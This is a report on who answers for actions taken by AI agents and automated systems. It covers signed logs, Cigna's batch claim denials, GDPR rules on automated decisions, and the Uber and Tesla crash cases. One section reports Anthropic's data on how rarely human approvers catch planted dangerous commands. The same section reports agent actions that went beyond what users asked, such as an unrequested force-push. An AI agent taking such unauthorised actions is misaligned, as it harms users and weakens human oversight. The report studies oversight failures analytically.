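| Did different people control the payment and the record? | Nothing | A list of who controls the agent, the key and the reconciliation |

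The signature largely satisfies only the test of whether the record was changed later. If the supervisor signed with a personal credential under controls like those in Part 11, the auditor would also have good evidence of who approved the refund.

### Who answers for the records

Both regulators attach duties to people and companies, whether or not a log names them. Part 11 requires written policies that hold individuals responsible for actions under their electronic signatures. Under Rule 17a-4, a senior executive or an outside party must sign an undertaking to give regulators the firm's records if the firm fails to do so. The executive can appoint deputies but remains bound by the undertaking. Unlike the refund entry, which only attributes a past decision to the supervisor, this signature creates a duty to produce records later.

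Courts can also hold people responsible who signed nothing. In United States v. Park (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a supermarket chain's president under the federal food and drug law after inspectors found rodents in a company warehouse, even though he had delegated sanitation to others. The Court held that executives can be guilty if they had the authority to prevent or correct a violation and failed to do so, but that they have a defence if they were powerless to prevent it. An equivalent rule for the refund would direct attention to whoever set the supervisor's workload and chose the approval screen. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires chief executives and finance chiefs to personally certify their companies' financial reports, with criminal penalties for knowingly false certifications.

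Neither the SEC nor the FDA lets a company escape its duties by hiring a vendor. The SEC's Rule 17a-4 expressly leaves a broker-dealer responsible for its records when an outside company stores them. The FDA treats contractors as extensions of the manufacturer, and it held a company equally responsible when the company blamed an AI agent.

The FDA's *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026), a warning letter, describes a Michigan company that used AI agents to write product specifications, procedures and production records. When inspectors pointed out that the company had sold drugs without first validating its manufacturing process, which the rules require, it replied that it hadn't known of the requirement because the AI agent never mentioned it. The FDA held the company responsible for failing to review the agent's documents. If the company resumes production and uses AI for this work, an authorised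 person in its quality unit must review and clear whatever the agent produces.

The FDA didn't need a signed log to reach this decision, because nobody disputed what the agent had written or who had relied on it. DLA Piper's *FDA warning letter highlights risks of using AI in drug manufacturing* (2026) advises companies to consider contract terms on data integrity, validation and changes to the AI tool. Such terms may help a manufacturer recover losses from its supplier or obtain the supplier's records, but the manufacturer keeps its duty to the FDA.

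The FDA's requirement for human clearance could easily become another approver field unless inspectors ask what the reviewer compared the AI-written document with.

### What inspections and penalties show

The FDA's letters are good evidence that inspections can expose bad records. Inspectors compared an audit trail with a usage log, looked in a recycle bin and questioned a microbiologist. Outsiders can't do any of this if a company only lets them verify its signatures. The FDA also placed all of Jaloma's drugs on an import alert, which lets border officials refuse them, and told Ava that its drugs were legally adulterated because of how it made and tested them.

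FDA warning letters are much weaker evidence that the rules prevent bad records. The FDA was still finding shared passwords and disabled audit trails 28 years after it issued Part 11. The letters cover companies that inspectors caught, so they can't show how many others complied, or how many would have behaved worse without the rules.

The SEC has imposed far larger penalties for missing records. In August 2023 it fined eleven firms a total of about $289 million, according to OriginStamp, a company that sells timestamping services. Employees had discussed business in messaging apps on their personal phones, and their firms had not preserved the messages. Unalterable storage couldn't have helped, because the messages never reached it. An agent log has the same weakness if staff can instruct the agent through a channel the harness doesn't record.

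Auditors often fail to gather enough evidence. In 2024 the PCAOB inspected 171 audit firms and reviewed parts of more than 800 audits. Its *Staff Update on 2024 Inspection Activities* (2025) estimates that in 39% of these audits, the firm signed its opinion without enough appropriate evidence, down from 46% in 2023. The rate for the four largest firms in the United States fell from 26% to 20%. Inspectors choose many audits because they look risky, so the rates for all audits are probably lower. A poor audit also doesn't mean that the company's accounts were wrong. The PCAOB's staff credit part of the improvement to closer supervision, more training and more work in person, but the figures can't show how much inspections contributed.

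Company-produced information is a persistent weak point in audits. Radical Compliance's *PCAOB Alert on Company-Produced Evidence* describes a staff report that found "significant and consistent rates of deficiencies" in how auditors tested such information and evaluated evidence from third parties. In one example, a vendor processed a company's revenue transactions. The auditors tested controls over the completeness and accuracy of the vendor's data, but not the controls the vendor had told the company to operate. An auditor could make the same mistake with a signed agent log by accepting the logging vendor's security report without checking whether the retailer had sent every refund through the logger.

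## Cigna's claim denials and the worth of a logged approval

Auditors treat a reviewer's signature as weak evidence that a review took place. The American health insurer Cigna needed very large numbers of these signatures because many US states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds. Cigna employs doctors, called medical directors, for these reviews. In March 2023, the investigative news organisation ProPublica reported with The Capitol Forum that these doctors were signing denials in batches without opening patients' files.

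### How PxDx worked

Cigna used to pay many cheap claims without checking them. Rejecting a claim could cost a few hundred dollars, because a nurse had to screen it and a medical director had to review it, so paying the bill was often cheaper. Alan Muney, a former pediatrician who joined the company in 2010, led a team that built a cheaper process. Cigna called it PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis":

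1. Cigna kept a list of tests and treatments, with the diagnoses for which it would pay for each one.
2. Software compared the procedure on a claim with the patient's diagnosis.
3. If the two matched, Cigna could pay automatically.
4. If they didn't match, the software sent the claim to a medical director for denial.
5. The medical director signed a batch of denials electronically, and each patient got a letter saying that the treatment was not medically necessary.

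A former Cigna doctor told ProPublica, "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time." Muney said no doctor or nurse reviewed these claims.

One of the letters went to Nick van Terheyden, a physician in Maryland whose doctor had ordered a $350 blood test for vitamin D deficiency. The test found the deficiency. On appeal, a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because van Terheyden had no earlier record of a deficiency, though such a record would almost certainly have required a test. An outside reviewer then found the test medically necessary, and Cigna paid. Cigna estimated in one document that only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial.

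### Where the 1.2 seconds came from

According to ProPublica, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims through PxDx in two months of 2022 and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That is about 100 hours of work in total. One medical director denied 121,000 claims in the same two months, which would take about 40 hours at the average pace.

The volumes come from an internal spreadsheet that listed each medical director and the number of PxDx cases they had handled. Former Cigna doctors said these were all denials. Cigna sent its medical directors a similar scorecard every month, showing how fast they cleared cases. ProPublica also attributes the 1.2-second average to company documents, but doesn't explain the calculation.

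Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that its doctors rejected claims without examining them. It said PxDx existed to speed up payment for routine screenings, and that it never stopped anyone from getting care because the reviews took place after treatment. One former executive doubted this explanation because Cigna had been paying all these claims before. A 2014 company presentation supports him. In it, Cigna estimated that adding one nerve test to the list would lead it to reject more than 17,800 claims a year that it had been paying, and save about $2.4 million.

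### Kisting-Leung v. Cigna

Patients sued in California in July 2023. The latest substantive ruling is the US District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), which Judge Dale Drozd issued on 31 March. On a motion to dismiss, a judge mostly assumes the plaintiffs' allegations are true and asks whether they would amount to a breach of the law, so Drozd did not decide whether the 1.2-second figure was correct.

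The patients' health plans promised that a medical director would decide whether a treatment was medically necessary. Cigna argued that it had kept this promise because doctors operated PxDx. But Drozd held that even if Cigna had discretion to interpret the plans, it could not read them as letting an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". He therefore let three patients claim that Cigna had breached its duties under the federal law on employee benefits.

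Drozd used the timing figure for a second claim, under California's unfair competition law. The state allows only a licensed physician or other competent health professional to deny care as medically unnecessary. He reasoned that if doctors spent 1.2 seconds on each request, they could not even be overseeing the algorithm.

Cigna won on other points. Drozd dismissed every patient's claim for the unpaid benefits because none had identified a plan term that covered the treatment. He also removed three patients from the claims about PxDx after a Cigna medical officer stated that every PxDx denial produces a separate letter and that these patients' claims had none. The patients had no contrary evidence. Drozd applied the ordinary rules on burden of proof, but the result depended on Cigna's records being complete, which the patients could not check.

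In its formal answer, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm" but admitted using it to determine whether some services were medically necessary. Cigna gives its fullest defence in the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), where it calls the 1.2-second figure inaccurate. It says the medical directors reviewed the procedure, diagnosis code, coverage policy and other basic information before approving a denial.

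The parties have since been gathering evidence. Under the *Joint Stipulation* (2026) of 12 August, one of the three remaining patients left the case. The *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), from later that month, reported that Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. The later filing also proposed a deadline of 29 October 2026 for the patients to ask to represent a wider class. The court had set the trial for 30 November 2027.

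Cigna's records have therefore both helped and hurt it. The core of its defence is that a doctor approved every denial, and the signatures support that claim. The timing data gave the patients their best reason to call those approvals empty, but it came from a tool for managing staff, which nobody designed as an audit trail. A company that logs only the approver's name and the time of approval would have the records that support this defence without creating the timing data that patients used to challenge it.

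### When EU law counts a human as involved

European data-protection law had to address token approvals because it treats fully automated decisions differently. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. Article 15 also lets people demand meaningful information about the logic of such a decision.

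Under guidelines the EU's data protection authorities finalised in 2018, a company can't avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement, for example by having an employee click on every decision. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied this test to Uber on 4 April 2023. WageIndicator's *April 2023* explains that Uber had deactivated drivers' accounts because it concluded that they had committed fraud, and that the drivers had asked for information about their data. Uber replied that its staff had reviewed the cases. A lower court accepted this in 2021, but the appeal court found that the reviews were no more than a symbolic act, according to Eurofound (2023), an EU agency that studies working conditions. BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment* reports that Uber had wrongly refused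 three of the four drivers' information requests. The evidence wasn't sufficient for the fourth driver.

The same court ruled against Ola, another ride-hailing company, on the same day. Ola's drivers had sought information about several things, including a "fraud probability score", an earnings profile and how Ola allocated journeys, according to the WageIndicator summary. Ola had already lost part of the case in 2021, when the lower court ordered it to explain the logic of a fully automated decision. That was the first time a Dutch court had recognised a right to such an explanation, according to van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021).

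In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice went further in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company. A bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave her a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and that the bank made the decision. The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that a poor score led to refusal in almost all cases. After this judgment, an earlier automated step may fall under Article 22 even if a human formally makes the final decision, and how often people depart from a machine's recommendation becomes important evidence.

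Later law has mostly built on these rulings. In 2025 the Court of Justice held, in a case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria, that people can demand an explanation of the procedure and principles a company actually used to reach an automated decision about them. If the company claims a trade secret, a court or regulator must weigh the competing interests. The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 made explicit that a decision counts as solely automated if there was no "meaningful human involvement" in taking it.

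If Cigna's patients had been in the EU, a signature on a batch of unopened files would very probably have failed the test. The company would have faced the consequences, because Article 22 doesn't transfer a decision to whoever approved it. But the test protects only people whom a decision significantly affects, so it would not help the retailer recover a refund its agent should have refused. The Amsterdam cases also concerned access to information and did not decide who should compensate whom.

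### How often people approve an agent's requests

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can ask its user for permission before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of these prompts, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the figure at 97% in August. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips the prompts.

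An approval rate of 97% doesn't prove that approvers are careless, because nearly all the commands may be safe. To find out whether approvers catch errors, someone has to know which commands were bad.

Anthropic therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers. They worked on coding tasks in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it had no effect on the system.

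| | Dangerous commands stopped |
|---|---|
| Human testers | 143 of 1,053 (13.6%) |
| Anthropic's automated check | 937 of 1,053 (89%) |
| Human testers early in a session | About 17% |
| Human testers after 50 or more prompts | About 5% |

A signed log of this experiment would contain 910 authentic human approvals of a dangerous command.

There are good reasons to be careful with these numbers. Anthropic was arguing for its automated check, which it was about to turn on by default. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose, so an engineer guarding a company's live database might do much better. But the command was clearly dangerous, which should have made it easier to notice than a lens cap's delivery date in a refund request. The drop after 50 prompts is also worrying for the retailer, whose supervisor handles several hundred a shift.

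The automated check also makes mistakes. In Anthropic's earlier test, it let through 17% of 52 real agent actions that went beyond what the user wanted. It usually detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) has not agreed to a force-push, a command that can overwrite the project's history. Someone reading a log after an accident could easily make the same mistake by assuming that an earlier approval covered what the agent did next.

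Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. For other changes, the automated check has been the default in new Claude Code sessions on several plans since 14 August 2026. The logs of those sessions will often show no human approver, which at least makes it harder to blame one. The question is then who chose the automated check and who is responsible for what it misses.

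### Does a logged approval make the approver responsible?

There is a serious argument that a logged approval makes the approver accountable. The approver is often the last person who can stop an action, and has accepted the job of doing so. If approvers could disown any decision by saying they were in a hurry, nobody could rely on an approval, and approvers would have little reason to read what they sign. The argument is stronger for Cigna's medical directors, who were licensed physicians and, if their former colleagues are right, knew they weren't opening the files.

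But the log entry establishes only part of this. A genuine approval meets Thompson's causal test of responsibility. His other test, about ignorance and compulsion, depends on facts that approval logs usually leave out:

| What the log would need | What it helps to establish | The camera refund |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly what the approver saw | Whether they could have noticed the error | The amount and the agent's reason, but no purchase date |
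| How long they had it open, and how many others were waiting | Whether they had time to check | Perhaps two seconds, with several hundred requests a shift |
| Whether they could refuse, and what happened if they did | Whether approving was a choice | Unknown |
| How often they refused, and how many bad requests they received | Whether the check worked | Unknown |

With these facts, the retailer's log could support blaming the supervisor in some cases. Approving a 94-day-old purchase would have been negligent if the screen had shown the purchase date in large type, the supervisor had received ten requests a day, and refusing had taken one click. For the actual refund, the same record would support blaming whoever designed the screen and set the workload.

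Each of these measures can mislead if a company uses it alone. A supervisor might open a request and go to lunch, and the log would show an hour of review. If managers require at least 30 seconds per request, people will learn to wait 30 seconds. The power to refuse is the hardest to record, because a "reject" button is of little use to someone whose manager complains about every rejection. The scorecards at Cigna measured how quickly doctors cleared cases, which gave them a reason to spend less time on each one.

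The refusal rate has to be compared with the number of requests that should have been refused. To make that comparison, a company can add a few test requests that it knows are wrong, as Anthropic did, and record how many the approvers catch. It can also track how often decisions are later reversed. ProPublica reported that a US House committee asked Cigna for documents about PxDx. The committee's chair pointed out that patients in Cigna's Medicare Advantage plans appealed about one in five refusals of prior authorization, and that about 80% of the appealed refusals were overturned. Those refusals came from a different process, and people probably appeal their strongest cases, so the 80% figure isn't an error rate for PxDx. But reversal rates are the kind of evidence that would show whether signatures followed real decisions.

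Companies may not want to collect the fuller record, because plaintiffs used Cigna's timing data against it in court. Regulators or customers would probably have to insist on it.

### Approving a batch instead of each action

One reply is that people shouldn't be asked to approve every action. Someone who approves a well-defined batch once, with time to think, may exercise more control than someone who clicks "approve" 300 times. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* recommends limited batches for this reason, and Anthropic's data gives the idea some support. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents for approval, but only 3% of individual permission requests.

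That difference suggests that people read plans more carefully, but it doesn't show that they catch more dangers, since a user might reject a plan because it is clumsy or because they have changed their mind. Planting a dangerous step in a plan would be a much better test.

The Cigna figures are also less conclusive than they look if doctors can meaningfully review claims in batches. A doctor who studied a batch of 50 claims for a minute would average 1.2 seconds per claim, the same as one who clicked without reading. An average can't distinguish the two, so a log of batch approvals needs to record the time spent on the whole batch and what the approver examined.

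Still, PxDx is a good example of a badly chosen batch. The claims all had a mismatch between two codes, but the patients differed in ways that could matter medically, and the doctors didn't see those differences. Van Terheyden's symptoms, which were in his file, justified his test. The plans had also promised that a medical director would decide medical necessity, and it is hard to describe approving a general rule as making that decision. The GDPR poses a similar problem, since a person who approves a rule in advance has probably not taken part in the decisions software later makes under it.

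Refunds are better suited to batch approval. The supervisor could approve up to 200 refunds for the day, each under $100 and for a purchase dated within the last 30 days in the sales records. Ordinary software would enforce those limits, so the $4,800 camera refund would go to a person with time to review it. The log should contain the terms of the batch and link each refund to them. If the limits turned out to be too loose, it would be fair to ask the supervisor about them, provided the supervisor had really set them.

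Approving refunds in batches can also let the same mistake through many times. If the software mistook the latest delivery date for the date of sale, the supervisor's single approval would cover every refund with that error, up to 200 in a day. The retailer would need to check a sample of the refunds against the original receipts, and the supervisor would need a way to stop the batch if the sample contained errors.

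## The Uber and Tesla crash cases: how vehicle records shaped blame

The operator of a self-driving test car has to catch the software's mistakes, which is much the same job as a supervisor has when approving an AI agent's refunds. But the car usually keeps a far better record of what happened than the agent does. After a fatal crash in Arizona in 2018, prosecutors charged the operator and not Uber. After a fatal crash in Florida in 2019, a jury ordered Tesla to pay $243 million, although it found the driver mostly at fault.

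### The last six seconds in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's test cars, a modified Volvo, killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The software was driving, and the operator, Rafaela Vasquez, was alone in the car.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Uber gave the NTSB the data from the car's sensors, software and cameras.

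| Seconds before impact | The software | The operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Driving at about 44 mph | Looks down |
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "vehicle" and "other" | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Predicts a collision and suppresses braking for one second | Looks up at about 1 second |
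| 0.2 | Sounds an alarm and plans to slow gradually | |
| 0.02 | | Starts to steer |

The software never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian, because its design didn't account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. It also discarded an object's earlier positions whenever it reclassified the object, so it repeatedly treated Herzberg as a new, stationary object while she walked steadily across the road.

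Uber had chosen the one-second delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The operator was supposed to handle real emergencies, but the software gave no warning when the delay began. If the car could no longer avoid a collision within Uber's braking limits, the software would not brake hard to lessen the impact.

Uber had also arranged for Volvo's emergency braking to switch off whenever Uber's software was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes could not prioritise between conflicting commands. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed the sensors worked perfectly, its system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Uber and Volvo solved both compatibility problems within nine months of the crash.

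### What the operator was doing

Vasquez told investigators that her personal phone had been in her purse and that she had been using the tablet operators used to report problems. The tablet's data showed that she hadn't touched it for 19 minutes. Cabin video showed her putting a phone at the bottom of the centre console before the drive, and looking down there for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads. According to streaming records, her account had been playing a television show throughout the trip.

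These records came from several systems, including a streaming service with no connection to Uber, so they were good evidence against Vasquez's account. But they didn't settle whether she was watching the show, because the cabin camera couldn't see the phone. Her lawyers later said she had been reading work messages on another phone and only listening to the show.

Nobody had altered the forward-facing video, but it showed a darker road than a person would have seen. Herzberg becomes visible in it only about two seconds before impact, which seems to support what Vasquez told police, that Herzberg "came out of nowhere", as ABC15 reported. But when police drove the same car slowly along the road at night, an officer could see a person standing in for Herzberg from 637 feet away. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity.

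### Uber's decisions before the crash

The vehicle data couldn't show why Vasquez was alone. Uber had used two operators in each car until autumn 2017, when it gave both jobs to one person to run more cars. It had no safety division and no formal safety plan.

Uber's cabin cameras gave managers a detailed record of whether operators were watching the road, but the managers seldom reviewed it. Between April 2017 and February 2018, they identified 18 operators who had broken the rule against using phones. They fired nine and retrained the others. The NTSB found no sign that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's video before the crash, although she had completed the route 73 times. The Post Office similarly made little use of Horizon's audit data.

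Uber also knew that pedestrians jaywalked. It used motorised dummies as jaywalkers when it trained operators on a closed course, but its software did not account for jaywalking.

The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and failure to deal with their inattention as contributing factors, and attributed all three to an inadequate safety culture. It also criticised Arizona's oversight of testing. The NTSB looks for causes and doesn't assign legal blame, and federal law bars the use of its reports in civil damages cases.

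### Why prosecutors charged only Vasquez

The local prosecutor had a conflict of interest and passed the case to Yavapai County. In March 2019 the Yavapai County Attorney wrote that there was no basis for criminal liability against Uber, but did not explain why. The NTSB's findings on Uber's safety culture came out eight months later.

A grand jury indicted Vasquez in 2020 for negligent homicide, a felony with a minimum sentence of one year in prison. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, according to The Independent. Under the plea agreement, the conviction would become a misdemeanour if she completed the probation. Because she pleaded guilty, no jury heard her defence or weighed her conduct against Uber's.

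The evidence probably explains part of the difference. The case against Vasquez concerned one person during one drive, and video covered nearly all of it. A case against Uber would have concerned decisions about software, staffing and supervision that many people made over months, an example of the problem of many hands. Arizona prosecutors can charge companies, but they would have had to connect those decisions to a crime, and Uber could have broken few state rules because Arizona had few for self-driving tests.

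Uber did face other consequences. It settled with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks, Arizona's governor suspended its testing, and it closed its Tempe operation that May. Because of the settlement, no civil court publicly examined Uber's design decisions.

### Blame and the nearest human

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in Vasquez's position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that a human operator can similarly absorb the blame for an accident, which protects the technology and the company behind it. Automation moves control from operators to designers, but people's ideas about responsibility change more slowly, so they still blame whoever was closest to the accident.

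One of Elish's cases is the 1979 Three Mile Island nuclear accident, which early accounts largely blamed on the control room staff. A valve had stuck open, but the light on the control panel showed only that the system had told the valve to close. She also discusses Air France flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after the autopilot disconnected and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand in conditions they had little practice with.

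The Tempe crash fits her argument in important ways. Uber's software did all the driving and left Vasquez to handle an emergency it hadn't warned her about. The NTSB found serious failures throughout the company, yet Vasquez was the only person convicted.

But Vasquez neglected her duty. Uber paid her to watch the road, trained her for three weeks and prohibited phone use. She could have taken control at any moment by touching the brake. She had far more power to prevent the crash than the staff at Three Mile Island had to prevent their accident, since they were working from a misleading panel.

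This is a good reason to hold Vasquez responsible, but not her alone. The NTSB described her distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, the tendency to stop paying attention to a system that rarely fails. Uber relied mainly on human attention for protection in an emergency. It had already caught other operators using phones when it removed the second person from the car. Under Thompson's test, Uber's managers can be responsible too if they should have known what was likely to happen.

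Experiments partly support Elish. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020), Awad, Levine and colleagues asked people to assign blame for hypothetical crashes in which a human and a machine shared control. When only one of them made an error, participants blamed that one more, but when both did, as in the Tempe crash, participants assigned less blame to the machine.

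Liu and Du found the opposite bias in *Blame Attribution Asymmetry in Human–Automation Cooperation* (2021). Across four experiments with 1,045 participants, people judged a crash more harshly when the automation had caused it than when the human had, and they blamed the automation and its creators more. Awad and colleagues' results are more relevant to Tempe, but their participants read short descriptions and never saw months of evidence about a company's decisions, which is the kind of evidence the jury saw in the Tesla case.

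### The crash in Key Largo

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. Autopilot can steer and control the car's speed, but the driver has to supervise it. McGee dropped his phone and looked down for it. The car went through a stop sign at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet, which struck Naibel Benavides Leon and Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside it. Benavides Leon, who was 22, died, and Angulo was seriously injured.

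McGee admitted that he would not have crashed if he had been watching the road. He settled with Angulo and Benavides Leon's family, who then pursued claims against Tesla. They argued that Autopilot had three design defects: drivers could use it on roads it wasn't designed for, it checked for hands on the wheel instead of using a camera to check for attention, and its emergency braking ignored obstacles outside the lane. They also argued that Tesla hadn't given adequate warnings.

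Tesla had defended earlier cases by blaming the driver, sometimes successfully. In the first trial over a fatal crash linked to Autopilot, the driver had been drinking and the jury cleared Tesla, according to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*. Benavides Leon and Angulo were bystanders, so Tesla could not argue that they had caused their own injuries.

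### The missing snapshot

After a crash, a Tesla's onboard computer normally packs its Autopilot data into a file called a snapshot and sends it to the company. Tesla can use the file to make a video showing what the car's systems detected and what commands they gave. The victims' lawyers began asking for this material in May 2023. *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025), from the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, describes what followed.

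Tesla found camera footage and some log data, but no snapshot. It had searched its indexes for the numbers that identified the car's computer and the trip, and it concluded from the failed searches that the car had never sent a snapshot. Tesla repeated this position for more than a year, including at court hearings.

The Florida Highway Patrol had kept the car's computers, and the victims' lawyers obtained them in August 2024. Tesla got more log data from a joint inspection that October, but still no snapshot. The lawyers then turned to greentheonly, a hacker who specialised in recovering data from damaged Teslas. Working from a copy, he found the data within minutes, marked for deletion, according to a Washington Post report quoted in FlowingData's *Hacker accesses crash data against Tesla in $243m ruling*. He also confirmed that Tesla had received the snapshot moments after the crash.

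Tesla admitted that the data had been on its servers all along, but said it had made an honest mistake. The victims accused it of deliberately hiding and trying to destroy evidence. They asked Judge Beth Bloom to enter judgment against Tesla without a trial, or at least to treat the design defect as proven.

In April 2025 Bloom refused. She found that Tesla had been negligent, but that there wasn't enough evidence of bad faith. The victims' experts also had time to use the data before the July trial. But she ordered Tesla to pay for obtaining and analysing the data.

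The dispute came up again at trial, where an accident reconstruction expert told jurors that Tesla had deleted the data after the crash, as Bolado (2025) reported in *Plaintiffs' Expert Says Tesla Deleted Data From Crashed Car*. A Tesla software manager said someone had probably deleted or moved the data by accident but couldn't explain how or why, according to a summary by the law firm Singleton Schreiber.

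### What the recovered data contributed

Both sides could use the vehicle data. The victims' lawyers said it would show that the car's radar had detected the stationary Chevrolet from more than 350 feet away. In its motion for a new trial, Tesla (2025) relied on records showing that McGee's hands had been on the wheel for the last 20 seconds. His foot was on the accelerator, which overrode the cruise control. The car had given him one audible alert and four visual ones in the last 75 seconds.

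Tesla argued that these records proved McGee alone was responsible. It also said it had tested the top-rated cars of 2019 and that none could have prevented the crash. But the same records could support the claim that Autopilot checked the wrong thing, since McGee satisfied the system by keeping his hands on the wheel while he looked for his phone. Deciding whether this was a defect required comparing the design with alternatives, and a log of the drive could not contain the information needed for that comparison.

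### The verdict and the appeal

In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. It assessed the compensatory damages at $59 million for Benavides Leon's parents and $70 million for Angulo. Tesla's share was

0.33 × $129 million = $42.57 million

The jury also awarded $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla, bringing Tesla's total to $242.57 million. Most of that sum was meant to punish Tesla's conduct rather than compensate for its share of the injuries.

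Tesla argued that the evidence about its handling of the data had turned the jury against it. Bloom had ruled this evidence irrelevant to punitive damages, but she let the victims' lawyers argue that it showed Tesla knew its design was defective. One of their experts later told the press that she thought the jury had based the punitive award on a cover-up. The verdict doesn't reveal the jury's reasons, but the snapshot's absence may well have hurt Tesla more than its contents did.

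Judge Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, finding that the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*, 2026). She also reasoned that McGee might have had trouble reading the warnings in the owner's manual, and that they were more like instructions (CarComplaints, *Benavides v. Tesla*).

Tesla's appeal was still pending in July 2026. That month the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the appeals court to overturn the verdict or reduce the punitive damages, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 (2026). They argued that large awards discourage useful innovation and that Florida law limits punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages. Electrek (2026) reports that Tesla also cites a pre-trial agreement that it says sets the same limit.

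The effect of that limit depends on which compensatory damages count. Three times the full $129 million is $387 million, so the award would stand. Three times Tesla's own share is about $128 million, and a cap at that amount would reduce the total to roughly $170 million. Tesla wants the punitive damages eliminated, citing a 2025 decision in which a Florida appeals court rejected them in another Autopilot case on what Tesla calls materially identical evidence.

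### Why the outcomes differed

| | Tempe | Key Largo |
|---|---|---|
| Who held the vehicle data? | Uber | Tesla, with another copy in computers that the police kept |
| How did outsiders get it? | Uber gave it to the NTSB | The victims' experts recovered it |
| What did it show about the human? | Vasquez looked down for five of the last six seconds | McGee kept his hands on the wheel and his foot on the accelerator |
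| Who examined the design? | The NTSB | A federal jury |
| Who faced legal consequences? | Vasquez, through a criminal conviction; Uber settled | Tesla, through a verdict now on appeal; McGee settled |

To convict Uber, Arizona prosecutors would have had to prove a crime beyond reasonable doubt, while the Florida victims mostly had to show that their claims were more likely than not true. The victims could also demand documents, question Tesla's employees under oath and present experts on alternative designs. If Herzberg's family had sued instead of settling, a jury might have assigned part of the blame to Uber.

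Besides a legal right to Tesla's data, the victims needed the car's computers, someone who could read them and lawyers willing to pursue the case for years. If the police had returned the computers and someone had wiped them, the victims might never have disproved Tesla's claim that the car sent nothing. EU law is meant to make this kind of disclosure easier, but the supplier of a hosted AI agent may hold the only copy of the agent's data.

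### What a signature would have changed

Signing the logs would have changed almost nothing in the Tempe case. Investigators compared Uber's driving data with Volvo's separate records and found them consistent. Other records discredited Vasquez's account without anyone proving that a file was intact. The car's log did not record Uber's decisions to remove the second operator and switch off Volvo's automatic braking.

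Signatures could have helped in the Tesla case. If Tesla's server had returned a signed receipt for the snapshot, and someone outside Tesla had kept it, the victims could have shown in 2023 that the company had received the file. They would still have needed a court order or another copy to see its contents. A tamper-evident log of deletions, with outside checkpoints, might also have shown which account removed the snapshot and when, provided the system recorded every deletion. That evidence could have supported or refuted the accusation of a cover-up.

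Neither measure would have revealed why Tesla allowed drivers to use Autopilot on that road, or why it checked their hands instead of their eyes. Design and testing documents can answer such questions, but only if the company produces them in a usable form. In October 2025 a Florida state judge sanctioned Tesla in another fatal crash case for repeatedly failing to produce testing records. According to Electrek, Tesla handed over about 123,000 pages four days before the hearing, and the judge called them "virtually useless".

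## The EU's logging duties and product liability rules

The victims of the Key Largo crash could prove that Tesla had received the car's data only because the police had kept the computers and a hacker knew how to read them. EU lawmakers have tried to make such evidence more reliably available. The AI Act will require "high-risk" AI systems to record events automatically. The new Product Liability Directive lets courts order a manufacturer to disclose evidence, and courts must sometimes presume that a product was defective if the manufacturer fails to comply. The Directive will probably matter more to people harmed by an agent, because the Act's logging duties start later and exclude many ordinary agents.

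### What the AI Act requires

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" throughout their lifetime. The logs must help to identify risks and major changes to the system, monitor it after it goes on sale, and monitor how deployers use it. Other articles cover keeping the logs, giving authorities access to them, and human oversight of the system. Most of the duties fall on the provider, the company that develops a system or sells it under its own name.

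| Article | Who has the duty | What they must do |
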